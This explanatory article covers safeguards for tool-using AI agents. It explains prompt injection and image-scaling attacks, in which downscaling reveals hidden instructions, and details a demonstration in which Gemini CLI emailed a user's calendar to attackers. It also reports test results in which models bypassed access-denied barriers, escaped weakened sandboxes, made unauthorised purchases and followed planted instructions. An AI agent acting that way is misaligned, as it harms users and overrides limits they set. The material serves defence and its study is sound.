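# Safeguards for AI agents that use tools: image size limits, previews, confirmations and limits on action

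## How AI agents act, and why what they read can misdirect them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools and read what they return. On its own, a language model takes in text (and, in many current products, images) and produces more text. The software carries out some of that text as actions, so agents now send mail, buy goods, edit files and run code for their users. They also read a great deal that their users did not write, such as web pages, incoming messages and attachments, and a stranger can plant instructions in any of it. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that even an image can carry instructions that appear only after software shrinks it, and proposed safeguards that apply well beyond images. Following an agent through one small job shows where such safeguards can act.

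### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to tell everyone in tomorrow's budget meeting that it has moved to three o'clock. The surrounding software, called the harness, assembles a text for the model that contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, and the user's request. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name (here `read_calendar`) and its arguments (here tomorrow's date).

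The model cannot open the calendar itself, so the harness reads the tool call, runs the matching program under the user's login and gets back the calendar entry, which contains a title, a time, four addresses and a description that the organiser typed in. The harness adds the whole entry to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to `send_mail`, with the four recipients and a short message. The harness sends the mail, adds a line to record that it went out, and runs the model once more. The model now outputs only a sentence telling the user that the job is done, and the loop stops because there is no tool call to run.

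Every action therefore passes through ordinary software, which can hold, change or block a tool call before it runs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) calls the harness a natural control point for this reason.

The assistant needs a connection to each service it uses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common, open-source standard for these connections. A calendar or mail provider can offer its tools in MCP's format, and any agent whose harness supports MCP can use them. The Forum notes that these standards let users permit or restrict particular tools for each task, though the protection depends on how carefully each developer implements them. The model also reads the results a connected tool returns, so an attacker who takes over the tool can put hostile instructions in those results, as well as run hostile code through the tool.

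### Prompt injection

Anyone who can send the user an invitation can write the description in a calendar entry like the one described earlier. That description might tell assistants to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. If the model then outputs a `send_mail` call to that address, a harness without further checks will carry it out like any other call. This is called prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user.

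Security researchers distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text, usually to override rules that the developer has set. In indirect injection, the text arrives in third-party content such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. Indirect injection is more troubling for an agent that works on someone's behalf, because the victim is the user, who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses "prompt injection" to mean only the indirect kind, and traces the name to the idea that a third party could slip instructions into a conversation between the user and the AI.

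A model may follow instructions in a calendar entry because it receives the entry and the user's commands in one stream. Older software often avoids a comparable problem by keeping commands and data apart. For example, a database program can receive a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the name never runs as a command. The harness around a language model can mark where the user's words end and the calendar entry begins, but the marks are part of the same stream, and they don't force the model to treat the entry as data rather than as instructions. The model can only learn a tendency to do so. Developers strengthen that tendency by training models on an instruction hierarchy, which sets the order of precedence among developer, user and outside content. Some also transform outside text to make its origin plainer to the model. Both measures make the model more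 likely to ignore instructions in outside text, but neither guarantees that it will.

Better marking would not remove a further difficulty, which is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user might reasonably tell an agent to "do whatever the organiser asks for", and the organiser's invitation might reasonably ask participants to circulate last quarter's figures. A hostile instruction can have the same wording as an honest one. They differ in who wrote the text and whether the user would agree to it, and the model may have no good evidence on either point.

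Attackers can misdirect an agent by putting instructions in the text it reads. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare the most effective attacks to social engineering, in which people pretend to have authority in order to manipulate employees. They reproduce an email from 2025 that looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claims that the reader's assistant already has full authorization to process employee data. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. They write that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

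### Harm with no outsider involved

An agent can also do damage when nobody has tampered with what it reads. If there are two budget meetings tomorrow, the assistant may email the attendees of the wrong one. If the mail service refuses to send to a long list, the assistant may find another account to send from, which completes the task but breaks a rule that someone set on purpose.

OpenAI tested for such failures before it released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of the model, describes tasks in realistic mail, messaging, browsing and sales applications. Every task could be completed safely, but ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions made mistakes likely. Without the policy that normally tells deployed agents when to ask for approval, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced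 a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of data, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. For unauthorised transactions, the rates were 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra.

A separate test began just after the model had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these attempts were in low-stakes situations, and the test lacked the outer controls that a real deployment would have.

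Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested for the same tendency in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Both companies designed their tests to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict what happens in an ordinary office. The steep fall between generations is progress, but the newest models still sometimes fail with no attacker present.

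Both sources of harm can also contribute to the same incident. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a machine that also held a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The instructions came from outside, but nobody had asked the agents to consult the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

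### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in their system cards, and the figures depend heavily on what counts as a trial. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, and reports the share of attacks that the model withstands, averaged over single queries. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. Other OpenAI models had a wider gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood about 99.95% of direct attacks and 96.23% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99% on direct attacks but withstood only 97.13% of indirect ones, so its indirect failure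 rate was more than ten times Astra's.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 curated attacks across coding, computer use and tool use, and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. With safeguards enabled, the estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic also reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because the attacks or the settings evidently differed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, also at 15 attempts, Anthropic gives 20.0% and OpenAI gives 27.0%.

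Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched late in 2026, offers a more even comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run).

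The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.2% and *k* at 15, this is about 3%. The measured rate for Opus 5 is lower, at 2.0%, as one would expect if successes are concentrated in a few scenarios that are much easier to break than the rest. An attacker who found one of those scenarios would succeed far more often than average.

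Attack success rates also vary with where the agent works and what safeguards surround it. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment produced no successes. On a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. VentureBeat later reported a much larger effect for Opus 4.8 in a web browser, where safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%.

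VentureBeat also reports that no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* likewise reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 129 independent trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and the test could not include attacks that nobody had yet devised.

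These percentages overstate a user's everyday risk of a breach, because most mail contains no attack. But someone who studies one particular agent and keeps adjusting the attack may succeed more often than these rates.

### Why developers add safeguards outside the model

Although these rates are low, research gives some reason to doubt that training will soon bring them to zero. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, retrained a separate version on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both versions on three attacks not used in the training. The tool that had found more attacks, 7,132 against 4,282, produced the weaker defence. At worst, attackers hijacked that version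 in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks, so the training kept addressing the same few weaknesses.

Their own method, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques, did much better. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts. But attackers that rewrote their text repeatedly, over around 250 tries, still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the team had picked as known weak spots. The models and the test were small, and a frontier model may well resist such attacks for longer. Still, according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

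Shadwell and Spânu illustrate the practical conclusion with customer service. A company that lets its staff grant refunds trains them to spot fraud, expects that some customers will fool them anyway, and has its systems cap the amount each employee can pay out. The cap works even when the employee believes the lie. A check in the harness has the same advantage over a trained habit in the model, since no wording in an email can override a fixed rule in ordinary software. The check also covers mistakes the agent makes without being attacked. A rule that stops mail to unknown addresses applies whether the tool call resulted from an attacker's text, a misread request or excessive persistence, whereas a filter that searches incoming text for attacks can't catch the last two.

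Image size limits reject images above a set size, so the software doesn't need to shrink them before the model receives them. Previews show the user exactly what the model receives and what a tool call will do. A confirmation holds a sensitive tool call until a person approves or refuses it. Limits on action fix in advance which tools, files, recipients and network addresses the agent can reach, whatever the model outputs.

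## How shrinking an image can change what it says

When a user gives an agent a large photograph, the model often receives a smaller copy. Large images take longer to process, and some systems limit image size, so the software around the model shrinks them first. The copy usually shows the same picture with less detail, but some shrinking methods ignore most of the original pixels. Someone who knows which pixels the software uses can prepare a picture whose small copy contains text that nobody can see in the large one.

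### Downscaling as sampling

Downscaling makes an image smaller by computing each new pixel from some of the old ones. When software shrinks a row of *n* pixels to *n′* pixels, the scaling ratio is β = *n*/*n′*, so shrinking 4,000 pixels to 800 gives a ratio of 5. To compute a new pixel, the software places a small window over the old row, multiplies each pixel inside the window by a weight, and adds up the results. It then moves the window along by β pixels to compute the next one. The window's width, σ, is the number of old pixels it covers.

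If the window is narrower than the step, the software skips pixels. It places the window *n′* times and uses at most σ pixels each time, so at most σ*n′* of the *n* pixels, a share of σ/β, affect the copy. The same limit applies vertically, so the share for the whole image is at most (σ/β)². With σ = 2 and β = 5, this is (2/5)², or 16%. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, about 10 million of the 12 million pixels would have no effect on the copy that the model receives.

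Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derive this bound and illustrate the skipping with a row of nine pixels that becomes a row of two. Their example uses bilinear scaling, in which the window is two pixels wide and the weights fall steadily from its centre to zero at its edges. The first window sits halfway between the third and fourth pixels, so the first new pixel is the average of those two. The next window sits exactly over the seventh pixel, which gets all the weight, because its neighbours lie at the window's edges. Only three of the nine pixels matter. (The windows in the drawing are 3.5 pixels apart, rather than the 4.5 that nine divided by two would give, but this doesn't affect the point.)

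Suppose that those three pixels are black and the other six are white. Someone looking at the full row sees mostly white, yet both of the new pixels are black. Area averaging uses a window as wide as the step and gives every pixel inside it the same weight, so each new pixel is the average of four and a half old ones, with the fifth pixel split between the two. The new row has one mid-grey pixel, at 56% of full brightness, and one light grey pixel, at 78%. This is closer to what a person sees in the full row, because the six white pixels now affect the result.

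The number of original pixels that affect the smaller image depends on the scaling method. When each side shrinks to a fifth of its length, nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one old pixel for each new one, uses 4% of the image. Bilinear scaling uses up to 16%. Bicubic scaling, with a window four pixels wide, uses up to 64%, although the pixels near the centre of each window have most of the influence. These figures apply where the window has a fixed width, as it did in the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues examined. In Pillow, another common imaging library, the window widened with the ratio for every method except nearest-neighbour, so those methods left no gaps between windows.

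Whoever makes an image can raise the ratio by making the image larger. Quiring and colleagues show the effect of the ratio with a picture that turns into a cat when the software shrinks it. With a window one pixel wide and a ratio of 4, the cat is invisible at full size. At a ratio of 1.3, so many pixels affect the result that the full-size picture becomes a visible mixture of the original and the cat. Widening the window to two pixels also makes the cat show, even at a ratio of 4.

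The researchers also asked 36 people to identify what they could see in manipulated images. Once the ratio exceeded 5, participants missed the manipulation in most of the images aimed at OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always spotted it in the images aimed at Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. The researchers could still control what the small copy showed when it was made with area averaging, but one version of their attack typically had to change around half of the pixels, and the hidden picture was visible every time. Area averaging also takes longer and can blur details that a model needs to recognise an object.

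### Aliasing

Someone can control the small copy because shrinking skips pixels. A fine pattern that looks like nothing in particular can turn into clear shapes through an error that signal processing calls aliasing. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares this to a person trying to copy the pattern on a moving ribbon by sampling it at regular intervals. The samples are enough to reconstruct a pattern that changes slowly, but if it changes quickly, the person misses what lies between the samples and may reconstruct a pattern that was never on the ribbon.

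According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, avoiding it requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, which for stripes means at least two samples for each repeat of the finest stripes. If the software samples every fifth pixel, it can capture stripes that repeat every ten pixels or more. But if the stripes repeat every five pixels, with four white pixels and then a black one, every sample falls at the same point in the pattern. The result is solid white or solid black, depending on where the sampling starts, and nobody could tell from the samples alone that the original had stripes.

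Aliasing is usually an accident, such as the false ripples that appear on a striped shirt in a small photograph. Scaling methods reduce it by blending neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the fine detail before sampling. If the window of blended pixels is narrower than the step between samples, blending is only partly effective. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, because the altered pixels form a fine pattern that matches the positions where the software will sample. People tend not to notice the altered pixels at full size, where they are scattered among many unaltered ones, but they are next to each other in the small copy.

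### From image classifiers to agents

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "dog" to a picture. Many classifiers needed images of one fixed size. VGG19, a standard research model, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software had to shrink almost every photograph first. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker could exploit this step, and Quiring and colleagues explained the cause the following year. In one of their examples, TensorFlow shrinks a picture of a cat and produces a picture of a dog.

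A classifier that outputs "dog" in this case has correctly classified the image it received. In adversarial examples, by contrast, small changes to an image cause a model to misclassify it. Quiring and colleagues point out that a model with perfect resistance to adversarial examples would still be vulnerable to this attack, because the image is replaced before the model runs. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the target size, but nothing about the model or its training data. The same attack could hide altered pictures in a training set, where a person checking the full-size files would miss them.

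Newer models are less likely to require one fixed image size, but Trail of Bits notes that the systems around them may still shrink images, and that fixed sizes remain more common on phones and other small devices. The possible harm has also grown, from a classifier giving the wrong label to an agent acting on the hidden text through its tools.

### The August 2025 demonstration

Trail of Bits showed the whole sequence with Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs in a terminal. The researchers connected it through MCP to Zapier, a service that lets an agent act in thousands of other applications. They used what they describe as the default configuration for Zapier's server, which set `trust=True` in Gemini CLI's settings file, so the harness ran every Zapier tool call without asking the user.

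The user in the demonstration then uploaded an image that looked harmless. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the smaller copy that the model would receive. When the software shrank the image, parts of its dark background turned red, making black text visible. According to BGR's *Security Researchers Hacked Google Calendar Using AI And Hidden Text In Images*, the text was an instruction to check the user's calendar and email any upcoming events to the researchers. The model used the Zapier tools to send the calendar data, and the user had no chance to approve the email.

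The researchers also got hidden text past the users of several other products:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, running a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface (API), which they reached through a command-line tool called `llm`
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model processed the smaller version. A user who checked the image again before continuing would not have seen the version the model used.

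An image that works against one scaling method, or one library's version of it, may fail against another, so the researchers had to work out which each of these products used before making an image for it. The attack therefore takes more work than typing a hostile sentence into an email. But common libraries offer only a few methods, and Trail of Bits published software that produces test images for the main ones, so this is only a modest obstacle. The firm says its tests confirmed that the weakness extends far beyond the products it names.

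Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and it describes the data theft step by step only for Gemini CLI. Its results show that the attack worked on products in ordinary use, but not how often it would work or how a newer model would respond to the same text.

### What had to go wrong

The theft depended on several conditions at once. Removing any one of them would have stopped it, and different safeguards deal with different conditions.

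| Condition in the demonstration | What addresses it |
|---|---|
| The user gave the agent an image made by an attacker | Caution with files from strangers, though people pass on other people's images all the time |
| The software shrank the image by a method that relied on a small share of its pixels | A limit on image size, so that no shrinking takes place |
| The user could not see the small copy | A preview of the image exactly as the model receives it |
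| The model followed the text in the image | Training against prompt injection, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out |
| The agent could read the calendar and also send email to a stranger | Limits on which tools the agent has and whom it can write to |
| The harness ran the tool calls without asking | A confirmation that shows the recipient and the contents before the email goes out |

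Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid downscaling and instead limit the dimensions of the images users can upload. If a product must transform an image, the firm says it should show the user the version the model will receive, even in command-line tools and APIs. It also recommends that text in an image not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. The firm advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems hardest to attack, while Quiring and colleagues are more confident that better scaling software can solve the problem.

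Of the three safeguards, the firm emphasizes confirmation most, as part of a wider effort to design agents so that a successful injection does little damage. This seems right, because a size limit and an image preview only address text that appears when an image is shrunk. Neither would apply if an attacker put the same instruction in an ordinary email or in plain view on a web page. A confirmation or a limit on recipients would still work in those cases, and the limit doesn't depend on the user paying attention.

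The size limit prevents this particular attack without any action by the user or the model. If the software never shrinks the image, the model receives the same pixels that the user can inspect.

### A product flaw or a permissive setting?

Trail of Bits presented its results as a weakness in production systems, but the theft of calendar data also depended on a setting that switched confirmations off. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* quotes no reply from Google, but the company explains the setting, called `trust`, in *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, its current guide to these connections. The setting is off by default. Google warns that turning it on bypasses all confirmation dialogs, and tells users to do so only for servers they completely control.

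A user doesn't control Zapier's server, so the configuration in the demonstration went against this advice. Gemini CLI behaved as configured. With `trust` off, it would have asked the user before making the Zapier calls, and the user might well have wondered why answering a question about a picture required sending an email to an unknown address.

But the researchers hadn't weakened the product to make their attack work. If the Zapier configuration came with `trust` on, as they report, it replaced Google's cautious default, and a person following the normal set-up could lose every confirmation without choosing to. Trail of Bits argues that coding agents in general, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, lack sufficiently secure defaults.

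The set-up command that Zapier now publishes for Gemini CLI doesn't turn `trust` on, so a new user who follows it keeps Google's default. But users can still easily end up with the same exposure, because the confirmation prompt for a tool call includes an option to allow every tool from that server from then on. Someone who picks this option to save time during a harmless task also approves later calls that might result from a hostile image.

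Google had fixed another flaw in Gemini CLI a few weeks before the demonstration. SC Media reports that the security firm Tracebit found a way to make the program run commands and send out data without showing the commands in its output. Tracebit reported the flaw on June 27, 2025, and Google released the fix on July 25. Google's vulnerability team said that the program's security model centred on sandboxing and that users without a sandbox saw a persistent red warning. Tracebit replied that the program ran without a sandbox by default.

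A sandbox on the user's computer would probably not have prevented the calendar theft. The calendar and the email account were outside the computer, and the agent reached them through Zapier, a service it had permission to use. A sandbox that allowed the Zapier connection would have let the hostile calls through too, unless something also checked what each call would do.

The `trust` setting explains why the data left, but not why the model received text that the user couldn't see. That mismatch also appeared in Vertex AI Studio, the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant, and turning `trust` off in Gemini CLI would not have changed it. It is fair to call the mismatch a product flaw, because no choice by the user caused it and the user could not have found it by studying the original picture. The confirmation was missing because of a permissive setting, which Zapier's configuration turned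 on and Google's software accepted for a server that sends email on the user's behalf.

Google has since described stricter safeguards for Gemini's own agent in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*. A separate component evaluates each action the agent proposes, and Google designed it to require explicit confirmation before high-impact ones. Fixed rules outside the model also restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send information to. Both measures are close to what Trail of Bits had asked for, but they cover the agent that Google runs itself. A person who connects Gemini CLI to an outside server still decides how much to trust that server.

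## Restricting image dimensions

When someone uploads an image larger than a model can process, the system can shrink it silently, as the products in the Trail of Bits demonstration did, or reject it with an error. The application can also resize the image before sending it to the model provider, and keep the smaller copy so that people and programs can check it.

Suppose an office agent has to read a scanned invoice of 5,000 by 7,000 pixels that a supplier emailed. With silent shrinking, the user has the large scan, the model receives a small copy, and the application may have no record of what the copy contained. With rejection, the model receives nothing until someone supplies a smaller file. If the application resizes the scan itself, resizing still reveals any hidden text, but in a file that the application can search or display before the model reads it.

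### The case for rejection

The argument for limiting upload dimensions, as Trail of Bits advises, has three premises:

1. An image-scaling attack needs a difference between the image that the user can inspect and the image that the model processes.
2. Resampling, in which software computes new pixels from the old ones, creates that difference.
3. The software does not resample an image that is already within the size limits.

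If all three hold, a system that accepts only images within its limits is safe from this attack, regardless of the scaling method or the attacker's skill.

When an application rejects an image, somebody has to deal with it, which is why Quiring and colleagues designed their defences to clean images rather than refuse them. A person chatting with an assistant can crop a photograph and try again, but an agent working through an inbox overnight can't ask anyone to do that. Its developer has to decide in advance whether it skips the attachment and reports the problem or uses a copy that the application has resized and checked.

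### What model providers do

Anthropic's API shrinks most oversized images by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models process an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one visual token, the unit used to measure length and price. The high-resolution tier, for Claude 4.7 and later models, limits an image to 2,576 pixels on its longer side and 4,784 visual tokens. The standard tier, for other models, limits it to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 visual tokens. When the API shrinks an image that exceeds either limit, it uses the largest size that fits both and keeps the image's proportions.

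A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches. The high-resolution tier keeps it at full size, while the standard tier shrinks it to 1456 by 819, a scaling ratio of 1.32. Both tiers shrink an image of 8000 by 8000 pixels, the largest the API accepts, to the largest square that fits their patch limits. That square is 39 patches (1,092 pixels) wide on the standard tier, a ratio of 7.33, and 69 patches (1,932 pixels) wide on the high-resolution tier, a ratio of 4.14.

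The difference between these ratios is large in practice. With bilinear scaling and a fixed window two pixels wide, at most 7% of the original pixels would affect the copy at a ratio of 7.33, and at most 23% at 4.14. At 1.32 the windows overlap, so the software would skip nothing. In the user study by Quiring and colleagues, people missed most manipulations aimed at fixed-window scaling once the ratio exceeded 5. The standard tier can go past that point and the high-resolution tier can't. (A service whose window widens with the ratio would leave no gaps at any of these sizes.)

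Developers can have the API reject oversized images instead of shrinking them. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, if a developer sets `"oversized_image"` to `"error"` on an image, the API refuses any request in which it would have to resize that image. It also refuses an image with this setting if it can't determine the dimensions. When a request names several models, the image must fit every model's limits. The error message for an oversized image gives its dimensions, the largest size that would fit, and instructions for switching back to shrinking, which a developer in a hurry may well follow.

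Anthropic's computer-use and browser-use tools let a model operate a desktop or browser by looking at screenshots. The API always rejects oversized screenshots returned to these tools.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting image dimensions is the accuracy of coordinates, not security. A model that operates a computer outputs each click as a position in the image it received. If the software has shrunk a screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to 1,456, a button in the middle is 728 pixels from the left edge in the model's copy and 960 on the real screen. An application that doesn't correct for the shrinking will click in the wrong place. Hidden text and misplaced clicks both occur because two versions of an image differ, so a setting made for one problem also helps with the other.

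Anthropic lets developers apply the setting to some images in a request and not others, and gives a logo as an example of an image that can be resized harmlessly. Resizing a logo is harmless for clicks, but a logo from a stranger's website can carry hidden text just as a screenshot can. A developer worried about injection should therefore apply the setting to every image that comes from outside.

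OpenAI lets developers choose a detail level, which determines whether its API shrinks or rejects an image that is too large. GPT-6 Astra's default is equivalent to `original`, which preserves the image's dimensions unless a side is longer than 65,535 pixels. The API rejects the image if it needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the largest square it accepts is 5,536 pixels wide. At `high`, the API shrinks an image to fit 2,500 patches, and at `low`, to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image sent to GPT-5.6. The image needs 35,344 patches, so the API rejects it at `original` but shrinks it to 1,600 by 1,600 at `high`.

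The table applies the published rules to three image sizes and shows how much the outcome depends on the model and the setting. The middle column uses the size of an ordinary 12-megapixel photograph, and the numbers in brackets are scaling ratios.

| Model and setting | 1920 × 1080 | 4000 × 3000 | 8000 × 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 (1.32) | 1269 × 952 (3.15) | 1092 × 1092 (7.33) |
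| Claude, high-resolution tier | unchanged | 2212 × 1659 (1.81) | 1932 × 1932 (4.14) |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | unchanged | unchanged | rejected |
| GPT-6 Astra, `high` | unchanged | shrunk (about 2.2) | 1600 × 1600 (5.00) |
| GPT-6 Astra, `low` | 512 × 288 (3.75) | 512 × 384 (7.81) | 512 × 512 (15.63) |

OpenAI's defaults have moved towards not resizing images. GPT-5.1 reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels, which would shrink the 8000 by 8000 image by a factor of more than 10 per side. GPT-5.4 shrinks it to 1600 by 1600 and GPT-5.5 to 3200 by 3200, whereas Astra rejects it. OpenAI recommends the `original` level for small text and exact coordinates, so the change probably has the same purpose as Anthropic's setting. An application set to `low` to save money loses the benefit, even for a modestly sized screenshot.

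Google sets its image budget in tokens. Its *Media resolution* recommends the `high` setting for most images, with up to 1,120 tokens each, and `medium` for PDFs, with up to 560. A separate `ultra_high` setting is for tasks such as computer use. In *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*, a post on Google's forum, a developer quotes Google's rule for the older Gemini 2.0. If either side of an image was longer than 384 pixels, the software cropped and scaled the image as needed into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels, at 258 tokens per tile. The developer's own token counts didn't match this rule. A token budget doesn't give the scaling ratio, so it is a poor substitute for a published limit in pixels.

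### Where resampling can still happen

The third premise, that software doesn't resample an image within the limits, has to hold for every program that handles the image. Suppose a chat application shrinks each upload to 1,000 pixels to save bandwidth and then sends it to Claude with the `"error"` setting on. Anthropic's API accepts the image because it is now within the limits. But the hidden text had already appeared when the application shrank the image, a step the setting doesn't cover. An application therefore has to check the dimensions when the file first arrives, before any of its own libraries process it.

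The compulsory rule for screenshots has a similar gap. A screenshot from a 4K monitor, at 3840 by 2160 pixels, exceeds the limits on both Claude tiers, so the developer has to shrink it before returning it. This reduces each side by a factor of 1.49 for the high-resolution tier and 2.64 for the standard tier, the same as if Anthropic did the resizing. But the developer can choose the scaling method and has the resized image.

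A web browser also resizes images to fit a page. If a hostile page shows a huge image in a small box, the resizing may reveal text hidden in it before the agent takes its screenshot, and the screenshot can be well within every size limit. A user watching the same window could see the text, but nobody would see it if the agent browses unattended.

A developer who resizes images in the application should name the scaling method explicitly, because defaults change between versions. Anthropic publishes code that computes the target size and suggests Pillow's `resize` function for shrinking the image, but its sample line names no method. In Pillow 6.0, the version that Quiring and colleagues examined, the default for direct use was nearest-neighbour scaling, the only method for which Pillow's window didn't widen with the scaling ratio. It is also worth keeping the `"error"` setting on, because,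 as Anthropic points out, a new source of images or a switch to a model on the other tier can bring back resizing on the server without anyone noticing.

Image dimensions are harder to control in PDF files. Anthropic's server turns each page into an image at dimensions the developer can't choose, and the `"oversized_image"` setting isn't available for the document as a whole. If a page contains a very large picture, the server has to resample it to draw the page. A developer who wants the same assurance for PDFs has to convert the pages to images before sending them, and is then responsible for that resampling.

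Anthropic's `"error"` setting still allows changes that don't resize the image, namely format conversion, orientation correction and padding, which adds blank space at the right and bottom edges. These changes shouldn't reveal hidden text the way downscaling does. Claude receives only the first frame of an animated GIF, while the user sees all the frames and may barely notice the first. A size limit doesn't prevent this mismatch, but an application can refuse animated files, and OpenAI's API supports only non-animated GIFs.

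### Unread text and the price of detail

Rejecting oversized images doesn't prevent prompt injection through visible text that the user doesn't read. For example, an attacker could put a hostile instruction in six-point type at the foot of a scanned contract. The injection can still work even though the text is legible at full size and the model receives exactly the same image as the user.

Raising the size limits could make it easier for instructions to reach the model without the user noticing them. Shrinking a page often blurs small print until neither a person nor a model can read it. At full resolution, the model can read it, but the user is no more likely to do so than before. Small print also contains information that users need, so this isn't a good reason to shrink images. But a developer who moves to a higher resolution removes one way for unseen instructions to reach the model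 and may add another.

Higher-resolution images also cost more. Anthropic says that on Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand images of 1000 by 1000 pixels cost about $5.18, and a thousand 4K images cost about $19.14 even after they are shrunk. With OpenAI, an image at the 30,000-patch limit uses 36,000 tokens, compared with 3,000 for an image that fills the budget at the `high` level.

An application can avoid both shrinking and rejection by cutting a large image into pieces that fit the limits. On Claude's high-resolution tier, for example, an 8000 by 8000 image could become 20 pieces of 2000 by 1600 pixels. Together they would use about 84,000 visual tokens and cost roughly 33 cents on Opus 5.5, compared with 4,761 tokens and about two cents for the shrunken version. Cropping to the relevant part is usually more sensible, since a crop keeps the original pixels and a question about an invoice total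 rarely requires the whole scan.

A strict limit will reject many harmless files. With `"error"` on, an ordinary 12-megapixel photograph fails on both Claude tiers. A developer who can't accept this could limit the scaling ratio instead, for example by resizing photographs up to a ratio of 2 and rejecting any that need a higher one. This is less certain to prevent the attack than rejecting every oversized image, but it excludes the high ratios at which the attack is easiest to hide.

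### Safer ways to shrink an image

Some services must shrink images despite the risk, so their choice of scaling method matters. Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging where its blurring doesn't harm the task. However, the altered pixels still contribute to the average, so faint traces of the attack remain in the smaller copy. In their tests, these traces weren't enough to make a classifier output the attacker's label, but they sometimes prevented it from giving the correct one.

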